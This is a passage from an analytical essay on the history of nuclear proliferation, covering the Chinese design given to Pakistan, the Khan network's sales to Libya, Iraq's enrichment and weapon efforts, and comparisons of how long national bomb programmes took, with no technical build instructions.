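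Dennis concludes that the Chinese gift had a "minimal effect" on Pakistan's speed, because the Pakistanis still had to learn to build the device themselves. Smith and Warrick, drawing on Khan, call it a virtual do-it-yourself kit that significantly speeded the work. None of them estimates when Pakistan would have had a bomb without it. Even if Dennis is right that the Pakistanis had to learn the skills themselves, the gift could still have saved them a lot of time, since a team that knows a design works can spend all its time learning to make it.

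### Two rival teams

Pakistan had two groups working on the bomb, and they disliked each other. The Atomic Energy Commission dated from 1956, and Munir Ahmad Khan, a former IAEA official, headed it from 1972 to 1991. A. Q. Khan's laboratory was founded for enrichment, but it also wanted to build the weapon. President Zia encouraged the competition for some time before making the Commission the lead agency. Whoever took notes at the Chinese lectures seems to have worked for A. Q. Khan, since they added cryptic remarks mocking Munir Khan's team.

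The Commission, the team they were laughing at, carried out its cold test first. But it had been working since January 1972, when Bhutto launched the bomb programme at a meeting, and Khan's laboratory did not exist until 1976. The tests are therefore not a controlled comparison of work with and without the papers, which may have helped the laboratory finish only a year behind despite its late start. It is also unclear whether the Commission had its own copy of the Chinese drawings.

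Pakistan does not seem to have relied on the Chinese design for long. Warrick and Slevin report that its 1998 test used a more modern one, and Albright told them that the Libyan papers did not appear to describe any weapon that Pakistan had built. Pakistani officials told Feroz Hassan Khan that Libya had received an alternative design from A. Q. Khan's laboratory, one that was not in the national arsenal. They had an obvious motive to deny that a smuggler had sold the country's actual bomb, but their account fits what Albright and the newspaper's sources said.

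China allegedly also tested a Pakistani bomb. The Nuclear Museum dates the test to 26 May 1990 and says the device was probably a derivative of CHIC-4. Reed (2008), in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, also describes a joint test around that time, after a decade in which Chinese laboratories had welcomed Pakistani scientists. Reed based his article on the travels of Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos intelligence chief who toured the Chinese weapon laboratories in 1990. Samar Mubarakmand, a leading Pakistani weapon scientist, has rejected the claim. If the claim is true, Pakistan learned from China whether the whole device explodes, which drawings and cold tests cannot show.

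### Libya's purchases

By the 1990s the network of experts, suppliers and front companies that had bought parts for Pakistan's centrifuges was selling them abroad. Its customers included Iran, North Korea and Libya, and it made an offer to Iraq. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, says nobody knows the full extent of what it transferred.

Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, had long wanted nuclear weapons. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, writes in its *Libya Nuclear Overview* that Libya reportedly tried to buy finished weapons from China in 1970 and from India in 1978. When those attempts failed, Libya tried to buy the means of making its own. After Qadhafi gave up the programme in December 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear programmes, pieced together the programme's history. The agency's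 closing account is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

In the early 1980s Libya hired a foreign expert to develop a centrifuge. NTI says he had reportedly worked for a German firm. Libya told the inspectors that it still had no working centrifuge when he left in 1992. The inspectors had too few records to say why he failed, but his case suggests that an experienced person cannot always supply what documents leave out. He would still have needed a workshop and trained staff, and Libya was short of both.

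In January 1984 Khan met a senior Libyan official, explained what enrichment required and offered to sell centrifuge technology. Libya declined because the official thought the country lacked the people for it. A second round of talks led to an agreement, and in January 1991 the network delivered some drawings and components. Libya set up a scientific committee to evaluate them, and the authorities decided the information was not worth what they had paid. In 1992 United Nations sanctions interrupted the deal, leaving much of the equipment in storage in Dubai.

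Libya went back to the network in 1995 and this time bought machines. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type, the L-1, and most of the components for another 200. By the IAEA's 2008 account, it first ran one successfully in October 2000. It then began to install three cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) but had finished none by April 2002, when it moved the equipment elsewhere for security reasons. It had never put uranium into any of the machines.

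Before the old machines were working, Libya ordered 5,000 of a newer type, the L-2, and later doubled the order. Components began to arrive in quantity in December 2002, but they did not include the rotating parts, without which a centrifuge is useless. When inspectors came in January 2004, they found the L-2 parts still in their boxes. American and British ships had intercepted another shipment at sea in October 2003.

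The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004) describes the training that came with the machines. Foreign experts taught Libyans about welding, power systems, quality control and computerised machining at sites in several parts of the world. According to Libya, none of them gave practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge, the kind of hands-on help that Collins's laser builders had needed.

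Libya also lacked a plant to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas its centrifuges needed. In the 1980s it had bought a uranium conversion plant in prefabricated modules from a Japanese company. The plant came without instructions for assembly or operation, and most of it stayed in storage until 1998. The Libyans assembled it and tested it without uranium, but the equipment for making hexafluoride never arrived. They therefore had to buy the gas from the network, which delivered about a tenth of the amount first discussed.

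The largest set of papers may have been the least useful. In the 1980s an intermediary supplied two boxes of microfiche with detailed designs for four plants, including one for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The core and sensitive parts of the designs were missing, and inspectors found no sign that Libya had built anything from them. The IAEA tracked down some of the engineers who had drawn the designs. They had known that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but they had not known who the client was.

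Hart and Kile conclude in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that Libya's "short cuts" did not bring it appreciably closer to a weapon because its scientific and industrial base could absorb so little. The supplier was also at fault for leaving out the rotors, and sanctions and Libya's frequent reorganisation of its nuclear authorities probably hindered the programme too.

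### The papers in the shopping bags

Libya handed its weapon papers to inspectors in two white plastic bags from an Islamabad clothes shop, Good Looks Tailor. According to Warrick and Slevin, one bag held drawings and the other held instructions for making the bomb and its components. Some sheets were clean and professionally printed, while others were smudged or handwritten, and many were "copies of copies of copies". The package included published articles from American weapons laboratories. A weapons expert who reviewed the papers called them "just what you'd have on the factory floor", with detail down to the choice of glue.

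A few key parts of the papers were missing. Investigators suggested that the pages might have been lost, that the network might have been holding them back until Libya paid more, or that the papers might have been a bonus for a customer who had spent a lot on centrifuges. One official called them "the cherry on the sundae". Libyan scientists told inspectors that they had not seriously studied the papers and did not know that anything was missing.

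Libya said that it had not tried to find out whether the design was credible. In May 2004 the IAEA called this "surprising", given how much effort was going into enrichment, and said it would have been logical to check which of the necessary skills the country had. According to NTI, Libya explained that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate the design and that it would have had to ask the supplier for help. A government about to build a weapon might have told inspectors the same thing, and the IAEA admitted that it was practically impossible to prove or disprove Libya's statements about which papers it had received.

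The inspectors therefore looked for signs of weapons work. They visited universities, factories, missile plants and a huge irrigation project, and found some useful machine tools but no facility for making weapon components. Their 2008 report concluded that Libya's capabilities were not suited to designing or making such components. It said only that Libya's account of whether it had ever acted on the papers was "not inconsistent" with the findings. The IAEA uses this wording only when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible evidence against it.

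### What Libya's failure can prove

Libya had a bomb design and built no bomb, but this is weak evidence that designs are worth little without skilled people. Libya had not produced any enriched uranium and was years away from doing so. (It held some highly enriched fuel for its Soviet-built research reactor, but the reactor was under IAEA inspection.) By the formula for time saved, no design could have brought its bomb forward, and even a team of Chinese weapon designers would still have been waiting for material in 2003. Libya also had the papers for only about two years before it gave up, and its reasons had little to do with the design. According to NTI, they included the cost of sanctions and a wish to restore relations with the West.

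We can therefore infer almost nothing about the quality of the weapon papers from what happened to them, and only slightly more about their readers. People able to use a weapon design would probably have noticed that some of it was missing, or at least have been curious enough to look. Even this is uncertain, because one American official suggested that the scientists might have put off working on the design until the rest of the programme was further along, which would have been sensible.

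Libya's centrifuge work is better evidence, since the Libyans needed that information and tried to use it. They had drawings from 1991 and assembled machines from 1997, but still took three years to get one machine running. Pakistan was enriching uranium two years after founding its laboratory, though its director knew centrifuges and its government gave the project priority. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete bomb-making system that Khan apparently promised. He points out that Qadhafi had already bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate, and that Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill.

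### Dangerous to its builder or useful to others?

Officials and experts have described the same drawings very differently. American officials told The Washington Times (2008) that the drawings were primitive and incomplete, and that the Libyans would probably have caused a serious accident if they had tried to set off a bomb based on them. Albright told Warrick and Slevin in 2004 that the design would be "highly useful" to countries such as Iran and North Korea. A European expert thought terrorists might want it too, because it was fairly simple and would fit in a pickup truck.

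These judgements are mostly about different readers. A gap in the drawings is dangerous to people who do not notice it, but a team that can do the missing calculations could fill it. Livermore's three beginners designed a whole weapon from public sources in under three years, so a few missing parts would probably not have stopped scientists of their ability. The officials who called the papers primitive seem to have agreed, because they had the papers flown out of Libya under armed guard and stored in a vault at Oak Ridge.

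Albright's argument was mainly about size. China had tested this warhead on a missile, and he thought it would fit North Korean and Iranian missiles, for which the Nagasaki bomb was far too big. Small weapons also require the most experience, so a drawing of a compact bomb that has already worked could save a country more work than a drawing of a crude one. It could also lead an inexperienced country to attempt a bomb too difficult for it to build.

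As in Libya, the design would have been of little use without fissile material, and Iran was still struggling to enrich uranium for most of the time it dealt with the network. It is uncertain whether Iran or North Korea ever received the Chinese drawings. American officials suspected that both had. In 2004 Albright described what the papers could do for the two countries, but he only asked whether they had copies.

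### Electronic copies

The IAEA reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and to spread. This included information on centrifuges and, "more disturbing", on weapon design. Members of the network also had documents on making and testing weapon components that were more up to date than a related paper found in Iran. Iran said it had never asked for the paper and had found it among others it had bought.

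In a news agency report carried by Dawn, a senior diplomat said the IAEA had known since 2005 that the network was offering a sophisticated weapon design electronically. In 2008 Albright wrote in a draft report that the smugglers had held plans for a more advanced and more compact device, and The New York Sun's *Pakistan Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Bomb Designs* relayed the concern that they might have shared these with Iran, North Korea and others. The United States could fly the designs in Libya's shopping bags to Oak Ridge. If the smugglers shared electronic files, however, no inspection could show that every copy was gone, because a file can be copied any number of times without becoming less legible.

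Libya's centrifuge programme gives some idea of what a complete set of files can do. Libya said that it had received its weapon documents only on paper, but it received centrifuge information electronically and gave inspectors two compact disks. One held a full set of L-1 drawings with manuals for assembly and testing, and the other held similar data for the L-2. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004) identified the drawings as similar to early European designs, so Libya apparently had much the same information that Khan had carried home from URENCO. Khan had used it to set up a laboratory that made its own centrifuges. Libya bought a machine workshop to support its programme, but it ordered its 10,000 centrifuges from the network and was still waiting for the rotors when it gave up the programme.

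## Iraq: published reports, purchased drawings and hired specialists

Iraq had much of what Libya lacked. It employed several thousand people on its nuclear programme, some of them trained abroad, and had run a nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, since the 1960s. In 1988 it obtained secret European centrifuge drawings, from the same family as those the Khan network later sold to Libya. But it still had no bomb and very little enriched uranium when an American-led coalition attacked it in January 1991 for invading Kuwait.

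After Iraq's defeat, the United Nations Security Council made it give up nuclear weapons work, and IAEA inspectors spent years finding out what the programme had included. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate counted 573 inspections between May 1991 and July 1997 in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997). Inspectors seized many of the weapon group's papers in September 1991. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the programme, defected, and Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages it had been hiding. The IAEA reported in 1996 that it had needed experts from member states to go through the centrifuge drawings among them. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) draws on Iraqi papers, interviews and Albright's own time as an inspector.

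### The bombed reactor

Iraq first tried to get fissile material from a reactor. It bought one, usually called Osirak, from France in 1976, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Israel believed that Iraq meant to make plutonium for weapons there, which Iraq denied. According to Albright, unofficial French estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made were about double the figure that Iraqi scientists had calculated in 1979, and Israeli estimates were about four times that figure.

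People still disagree about what the raid achieved. MacKenzie and Spinardi say it was one reason for Iraq's slow progress, because it pushed the country from plutonium to enrichment, which most experts consider harder. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the British-trained physicist who led the enrichment work, told inspectors that the attack had been a good catalyst and that his programme could not have gone ahead without it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the raid essentially pointless because the reactor was so badly suited to making plutonium. The review was of *Unclear Physics*, a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes by the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer.

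Jafar had an interest in telling foreigners that the bombing had backfired, but the dates support his claim. The government set up an enrichment office in January 1982, seven months after the raid. Whether enrichment brought Iraq nearer to a bomb than the reactor would have depends on disputed estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced.

### Calutrons from the library

In the second half of 1981 Iraqi scientists compared methods of enriching uranium and chose the calutron, a machine that separates isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had declassified much of the technology after the war. According to Albright, the Iraqis chose the method because the open literature described it well, the basic science was manageable, and Iraq could design and build its own prototypes. The machines also had no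 fast-moving parts, which suited engineers with little experience. The Iraqis expected the work to require long research and a lot of money and labour, but they thought centrifuges were too difficult for them.

Iraq used published work sensibly to narrow the routes, but building the machines took much longer than choosing them. Jafar's staff first separated uranium isotopes in January 1986, and in 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The plant was to hold 90 machines, but by January 1991 it had only eight. Their parts broke down constantly. In their best month, November 1990, the eight machines produced at about 5 per cent of the planned rate, and the uranium was much less enriched than it should have been.

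Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official who later left the country, said that the programme's one small batch of highly enriched uranium was partly a trick to quiet Jafar's critics. Albright found that the records fit this explanation, since the batch came from a single period in 1989 and Iraq made no more.

The United States went from a laboratory calutron to the Hiroshima bomb in under four years, and it had to invent the machine. Iraq had the published results and nine years, but did not get as far. Money explains some of the difference. Albright puts Iraq's spending on all its enrichment methods at more than $1 billion. Brookings gives $1.19 billion for wartime Oak Ridge, in dollars that bought about six times as much as those of the 1980s. Iraq was also at war with Iran until 1988. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion and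 reported in 2004, found that Iraq took no serious steps to build a nuclear infrastructure until late in that war.

Besides limited means, Iraq had too few people who could keep its machines running. It had planned to equip a twin plant at Ash Sharqat at about the same time as Tarmiya, then put it off. One reason the Iraqis gave was that they could not train staff for two sites at once, and Tarmiya was already short of trained people. By Albright's account, Iraqi engineers had nonetheless improved on parts of the American design, and they called their machines "Baghdadtrons".

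The inspectors also had trouble interpreting documents. In 1991 Iraqi officials declared an "availability" of 35 per cent for the experimental machines at Tuwaitha. The inspectors took this to mean that the machines had reached their planned output 35 per cent of the time, but the Iraqis meant the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected. Using monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized, Albright calculated that the machines had run at the equivalent of full output for only about 15 per cent of 1990. Like the length of the wire in Collins's laser, the meaning of "availability" could have been written in one sentence, but the people who used the term had no reason to write it down.

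### A centrifuge from published reports

Iraq turned to centrifuges late, partly because of a quarrel. A group under Mahdi Obeidi had spent years on gaseous diffusion, another method of enrichment, with little success. In August 1987 it left Jafar's organisation for a new site at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, and began work on centrifuges under Hussein Kamel. Some inspectors attributed the split to a clash of personalities. Hamza said that Obeidi had boasted to Kamel that he could separate uranium, and that Kamel had called his bluff.

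The group could choose between two published designs. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, developed one in the 1930s and 1940s. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, developed a better one while a prisoner in the Soviet Union, repeated the work in America and described it in a 1960 report. Carrigan, citing Obeidi's memoir *The Bomb in My Garden* (2004), writes that the specifications in Zippe's report helped the Iraqis.

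Albright says that Obeidi's group seems to have understood that the Zippe type of centrifuge was more practical, but began with the Beams type because it was more accessible. The group had built a Beams centrifuge by the end of 1987, only months after starting, but it shook, leaked and used too much power. It also would not reach its planned speed, and for a long time the group did not know why, until it imported better measuring equipment. In mid-1989 the group was still testing the machine with substitute gases, mainly because it turned too slowly to separate uranium noticeably. Iraq had quickly built a working model of a centrifuge from open literature alone, but did not enrich uranium with it.

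### What the Germans brought

Early in 1988 the Iraqis sought help from a German engineering company that was half owned by an Iraqi trading firm and already supplied their missile programme. ExportControls.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes what happened next, drawing on German court cases and interviews with the people involved. The company sent Walter Busse, a retired specialist who had made centrifuge parts for URENCO. Busse recommended a former colleague, Bruno Stemmler, a physical chemist who felt that their old employer had undervalued him.

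In August 1988 the two men flew to Baghdad with one of the company's owners. At Frankfurt airport Stemmler opened a blue cloth bag and showed Busse a thick stack of centrifuge papers. The owner got nervous and changed his seat, saying he wanted to avoid Stemmler's smoke. Over dinner in Baghdad, after the Iraqis had taken the papers away, the owner asked whether this was dangerous. Stemmler answered that the "documents are my know-how" and that he could do what he liked with them.

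Stemmler's papers held classified designs for two early URENCO-type centrifuges, descended from Zippe's design, and he later supplied about 70 secret technical reports. Senior Iraqis said the August visit "provided a clear road". By June 1990, according to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq had built two centrifuges of the new type with foreign help and tested one of them with uranium. At the start of 1991 it was running a single centrifuge successfully on a test stand and constructing buildings for a small cascade.

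Iraq tested a centrifuge with uranium about 22 months after Stemmler brought the drawings. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan needed roughly two years to reach its first enrichment, and Libya needed nine years from its first drawings to get one machine running without uranium. Iraq's speed was partly due to buying parts abroad. Its engineers had failed to make good parts for the Beams machine, so late in 1988 they decided to order key components for 50 centrifuges from European firms. Tighter export controls stopped some deliveries, but enough arrived for the research to continue.

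The papers and the men came on the same aeroplane, so it is hard to say which mattered more, but the Iraqis' descriptions give some idea. They valued Busse for his advice on fine machining and on which companies to approach. He also impressed them by getting a large drill to work in an arms factory, which took him two days. Stemmler could hear that something was wrong with the vacuum system at Rashdiya as he walked up to the building, and he fixed it fairly easily. The Iraqis questioned him for hours, often alone, because they thought he would say less in front of colleagues. ExportControls.info judges much of what he told them to be as valuable as his documents. The Iraqis especially liked a third German, Karl Heinz Schaab, who joined in 1989, because he was "very good with his hands".

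Stemmler also described a finishing process that he had helped to invent. He held the patent but thought it was insufficient for learning the process. He gave the Iraqis enough written information to begin, but said that it "takes a long time to develop a feeling for the process" and that he expected to spend many months experimenting with them. As a paid consultant he had good reason to say this, but Collins found the same sort of knowledge missing from laser papers.

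The Iraqis found some of Busse's knowledge out of date, and the owner who had hired him complained that he contradicted himself. The German company agreed to make about 50 of the rotating cylinders for Iraq but could not make them accurately enough, which delayed the programme.

Senior Iraqis also said that without their experience of the Beams machine, Stemmler's drawings "might have looked strange". If so, the disappointing year with published designs partly served to prepare them to understand the drawings. The Libyan committee that looked at centrifuge drawings in 1991 had no working machine to compare them with. The Iraqi account is only one recollection, but it agrees with what happened to Chinese scientists and their bag of Soviet shreds.

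Iraq also sent about 20 people to Germany in the second half of 1989 for courses in subjects such as welding and vacuum technology, run by a company that built cascades for URENCO. The company did not know what the training was for. The Iraqis later said they had slipped into closed areas of the plant and copied the piping layout. The company cancelled the next year's courses when the West German government grew suspicious.

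Iraq fits poorly with Carrigan's rule that successful states do without foreign recruits, because it hired some for the part of its programme that then improved fastest. Nobody knows whether the programme would have succeeded, because the war stopped it. Albright calls the foreign designs "critical, but not sufficient", which seems right of the foreign specialists too.

### Five designs and no weapon

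Iraq began serious work on the weapon itself in 1987, when Hussein Kamel ordered a study of the steps required. The following year it began building a weapon development site at Al Atheer, and planned to have its first bomb by the summer of 1991.

MacKenzie and Spinardi use Iraq to test the idea that a country can now buy machines and software that supply the knowledge earlier programmes had to learn. The Iraqis had searched the published literature thoroughly and successfully. They had also bought weapons-related computer programs and a good deal of specialised Western equipment, although export controls stopped some purchases. By 1991 they had produced at least five designs. David Dorn, an American weapons designer who assessed them, called them "all primitive" but said that each improved on the one before. None was final, and the Iraqis had not yet tested a complete assembly, even one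 without nuclear material.

The Iraqi group's first design of 1988 was too heavy for an Iraqi missile, so their superiors told them to make it lighter. They were not confident that a lighter device would implode properly, and Western experts thought the compromise they were considering was unsafe. One inspector said that he would not want to be around if the device fell off his desk. Livermore's three beginners had avoided this problem by designing a device too big for a missile. The Iraqi group's superiors could not judge the difficulty of what they had ordered, which was a harder weapon than the group had the experience to design.

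MacKenzie and Spinardi quote the verdict that Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel" was its "lack of skilled personnel", and apply it to the weapon as well as to enrichment. The evidence is good for enrichment but weaker for the weapon, because they count the programme from the mid-1970s, which makes it look very slow. The weapon group had existed for only about three years when the bombing began, and inspectors thought it could have finished a design by the middle or end of 1991 if it solved certain technical problems. That is not obviously slow compared with Khariton's laboratory, which had Fuchs's description to work from, although finishing a design is a much smaller achievement than exploding a bomb.

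### How close Iraq was

Two weeks after invading Kuwait in August 1990, the Iraqi leadership ordered a short cut to a bomb. The IAEA regularly inspected the highly enriched fuel for Iraq's research reactors. Iraq planned to take this fuel between inspections, enrich part of it further and have one bomb within six months. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes a schedule in which the final stage of weapon work would take place by April 1991.

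Albright thinks the crash programme was several months behind when the bombing began and was unlikely to produce a device before the summer or the end of 1991. A missile warhead would have taken much longer. The Iraq Survey Group lists the obstacles as the unbuilt cascade that was to enrich the fuel, the recovery of the uranium and the weapon design.

Without the short cut, Iraq was further from a bomb. Albright calculates that Tarmiya could not have made enough enriched uranium for a first bomb before mid-1993 from natural uranium, or before 1992 if Iraq found partly enriched uranium to feed it. He would add at least a year or two to either date. Iraq planned to open its centrifuge plant in 1994. ExportControls.info rates Iraq's prospects higher, estimating that centrifuges would probably have supplied enough uranium for several weapons a year by the mid-1990s.

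Much of the disagreement comes from mixing these two programmes, and the formula for time saved shows how different they were. Count from April 1988, when the weapon group took its settled place in the nuclear organisation. A design finished at the end of 1991 makes *D* about 3.7 years, and uranium from Tarmiya in mid-1993 makes *M* about 5.2. If somebody had given Iraq a proven design that saved a year of work, then

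time saved = max(5.2, 3.7) − max(5.2, 2.7) = 0.

With reactor fuel ready by April 1991, as the crash plan required, *M* falls to 3.0 years, and

time saved = max(3.0, 3.7) − max(3.0, 2.7) = 0.7.

That is about eight months, for a single bomb, and only if the uranium had been ready on time, which looks unlikely.

### The offer from Khan

Such a design may have been for sale. In October 1990, while the crash programme was under way, an intermediary for A. Q. Khan offered to help Iraq build nuclear weapons. Iraq did not take up the offer before the war. The New York Review of Books gives only one reason, that the Iraqis did not trust Khan. The reviewer adds that they were not going to use centrifuges anyway, but by then centrifuges were one of their two main routes to enriched uranium.

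Khan's centrifuge technology would have added little to what Stemmler had brought. The bomb design that Khan later sold to Libya would have been more useful to Iraq, whose designers could have understood it and were not satisfied with any of their own. But Iraq could have used the drawings only if it trusted them or had time to check them, as Khariton's staff had checked theirs, and the bombing was three months away.

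Inspectors never resolved the matter. The IAEA (1998) reported that Iraq had given it some information in December 1997 about a specific foreign offer but had said it could not provide more.

### After 1991

The war and the inspectors destroyed most of the plants, but Iraq tried to keep its nuclear documents. In May 1991 Kamel had documents and equipment hidden from the inspectors, and ordered that a senior scientist keep at least one set of all the nuclear papers. Iraq did not admit the purpose of Al Atheer until October 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and concealed much of the centrifuge and weapon design work until Kamel defected. The Iraq Survey Group believed that Iraq never gave the IAEA a full set of the German documents. Obeidi had kept centrifuge papers and components himself and buried them in his garden, which his memoir's title refers to.

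Iraq also tried to keep its nuclear staff. From 1992 it spread them around military factories and research centres, and one scientist said the aim was to hold them together for a future weapons programme. The government stopped scientists from leaving their jobs or the country, and in the late 1990s it raised their pay. They worked on rebuilding the country and on air defence projects that one inspector called "unreal career fields", including electric guns that had little prospect of working.

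In 1993 the CIA believed that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, and estimated that it could make enough material for a bomb in five to seven years if sanctions and inspections ended. According to an analysis by The Washington Institute, Iraq had kept the most important assets, namely experienced scientists, an industrial base and a viable weapon design, and would probably succeed in building a bomb if it could get uranium on the black market. Albright warned that Iraq could restart its programme at fairly short notice.

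The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. It found no sign of concerted efforts to restart it, although several senior Iraqis assumed that he would do so once sanctions ended. The group concluded that the programme's "intellectual capital decayed". The group's head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate in October 2004 that the time Iraq would have needed to build a weapon "tended to increase" throughout the sanctions, as The Washington Times (2004) reported.

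It is uncertain how much of that increase came from fading skill. A country whose plants have been destroyed needs longer to make a bomb even if its scientists forget nothing. The investigators did not measure anyone's ability, and their witnesses, who were talking to an occupying power, had reason to make the programme sound dead. The investigators also thought that some of the scientists' later jobs had preserved useful skills. But what they found at the sites was consistent with the interviews, and a dozen years is long enough for a team to age and its machinists to leave.

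The forecasts described what Iraq could do if it tried, so they were not exactly refuted, but they treated papers and people as a programme that could simply be resumed. According to the survey group, a restart would have meant developing and testing centrifuge manufacture again, making thousands of centrifuges and learning to operate them together. Iraqi engineers had never done most of this, even in 1990, so neither their memories nor what Obeidi had buried in his garden could have supplied the experience.

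### Iraq's papers on the internet

In March 2006 the American government put captured Iraqi documents online. Its forces had found 48,000 boxes of them, and Republicans in Congress hoped that publication would help the public understand how dangerous Saddam had been. About a dozen of the documents covered Iraq's nuclear work before 1991. *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad, 2006) reports that officials quickly removed two of these after scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained that some were sensitive. Two weeks later, on 2 November, the government closed the whole site after The New York Times asked about further complaints.

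Some of these documents had come from the IAEA. According to *U.S. Reveals WMD Secrets* (2006), IAEA officials feared they could help states such as Iran, and had protested privately to the American ambassador the week before. Experts told the Times that the documents amounted to a basic guide to building an atom bomb. A spokesman for the director of national intelligence said officials would review the site to make sure its contents were "appropriate for public viewing" (Cornwell, 2006, *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website*).

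Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter Secrecy News for the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* that people had been announcing the loss of the bomb's secret since the Smyth Report. He agreed that officials should protect sensitive data and that some weapon secrets remained, but the basics had been public for decades, and he thought that calling such papers "cookbooks" grossly exaggerated their usefulness. He also noted that the Times had not reported a proposal to export bomb-grade uranium to Canada, which the American nuclear regulator had published a week earlier.

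A weapons programme can fail and still leave good notes, and a record of calculations, measurements and dead ends could spare another team some work. An editorial in The Washington Times (2006) was therefore wrong to argue that the story "cuts both ways" because Iraq's files could be dangerous only if its programme had been very advanced. The most likely beneficiary would be a country that could check the results in its own laboratory, which is presumably why the inspectors mentioned Iran rather than terrorists.

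Even Iran could not have copied a finished Iraqi weapon from the files, because Iraq had never settled on a final design. Iran had also only begun enriching uranium that year, so it would still have lacked the material for a weapon. The IAEA's worry was still reasonable, because Iran could have kept any copies made before the site closed and used them once it had enough material.

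## Comparisons across many programmes: management, foreign help and skill

Iraq obtained published reports, bought drawings and hired specialists, but after nine years it still had no bomb. It lacked trained people, time and competent managers all at once, so we can't tell from its history which shortage was to blame. Several scholars have tried to get round this problem by comparing many programmes. Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because the scholars counted different things.

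### How long the programmes took

MacKenzie and Spinardi listed the programmes that had succeeded by the mid-1990s, with rough dates for each one's start and first test or weapon. They concluded that every later programme seemed to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), made a longer list with somewhat different dates. The figures below are the number of years each country took.

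| Country | MacKenzie and Spinardi | Hymans |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 5 | 6 |
| France | 5 | 6 |
| China | about 9 | 9 |
| Israel | about 11 | 15 |
| India | about 10 | 10 |
| South Africa | 8 | 5 |
| Pakistan | no end date | 18 |
| North Korea | not listed | 29 |

Both lists date the start of the American programme to 1942. A start date of 1940 would make the Soviet programme the faster of the two. The lists differ by three years on South Africa because MacKenzie and Spinardi date the start of its programme to 1971 and Hymans dates it to 1974.

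The figures also combine design time with the time spent making material, which can obscure why a project took as long as it did. According to Hymans, India was the only country on his list with ready access to separated fissile material when its project began. It should have been among the fastest if material set the pace, but it took ten years. MacKenzie and Spinardi report only one serious technical problem there, so India may have been slow mainly because its government was in no hurry. Its project was officially for a "peaceful" explosive. Wartime America and Stalin's Soviet Union, by contrast, were in a great hurry and spent heavily.

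### The projects that failed

A list of successes also can't show why programmes fail, so Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, included the failures. He began with a widely used data set by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, and counted only states that had decided to build a bomb, not those that had merely explored the idea. He timed each programme from that decision until the country first tested a bomb successfully, put an untested one into service or gave up. He left out Argentina, which he had concluded never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia, whose leader, Tito, ordered one in 1974.

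This gave him seventeen projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by the time he wrote (Pakistan's, South Africa's and North Korea's), in about seventeen years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria had ended theirs without a bomb, and the outcome of Iran's was still uncertain.

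The difference in success rates is unlikely to be luck. There are 8,008 ways to choose six failures from the sixteen finished projects, and only 84 of them put all six after 1970, so the probability of this by chance is about 1 per cent. The evidence for a difference in speed is much weaker, because the later average comes from only three countries, which took 18, 5 and 29 years. Two of those figures are debatable. Hymans counts 18 years for Pakistan, up to 1990, although A. Q. Khan told his president in December 1984 that a weapon was ready. Hymans counts 29 for North Korea, up to its 2009 test, because he judges that the 2006 test failed. If Khan was right and the 2006 test counts, the three took 12, 5 and 26 years, and the average falls to about 14, still twice the earlier figure.

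"Failed" is a strong word for some of the projects. Syria's ended after six years, when Israel bombed its suspected reactor. South Korea's ended after eight years and Iraq's after nine, the same time China took to succeed. We can't tell from the record whether a programme stopped early by bombs or diplomatic pressure would have succeeded if it had continued.

Even so, the trend is the opposite of what most experts expected. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making a bomb. Hymans also quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons programme, who thought a well-industrialised country could build one in under three years.

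He considers several more refined technical explanations and finds them inadequate. Prior experience with nuclear technology should have favoured the later projects, most of which began in countries that had already run a research reactor for years, while the Americans, Soviets and British had started with almost nothing. Enriching uranium may be harder than making plutonium, but most countries tried both, and the United States finished both at nearly the same time. He thinks leaders' determination, the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty (in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons), alliances, military threats and money all matter somewhat but don't solve the puzzle.

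### Managing scientists

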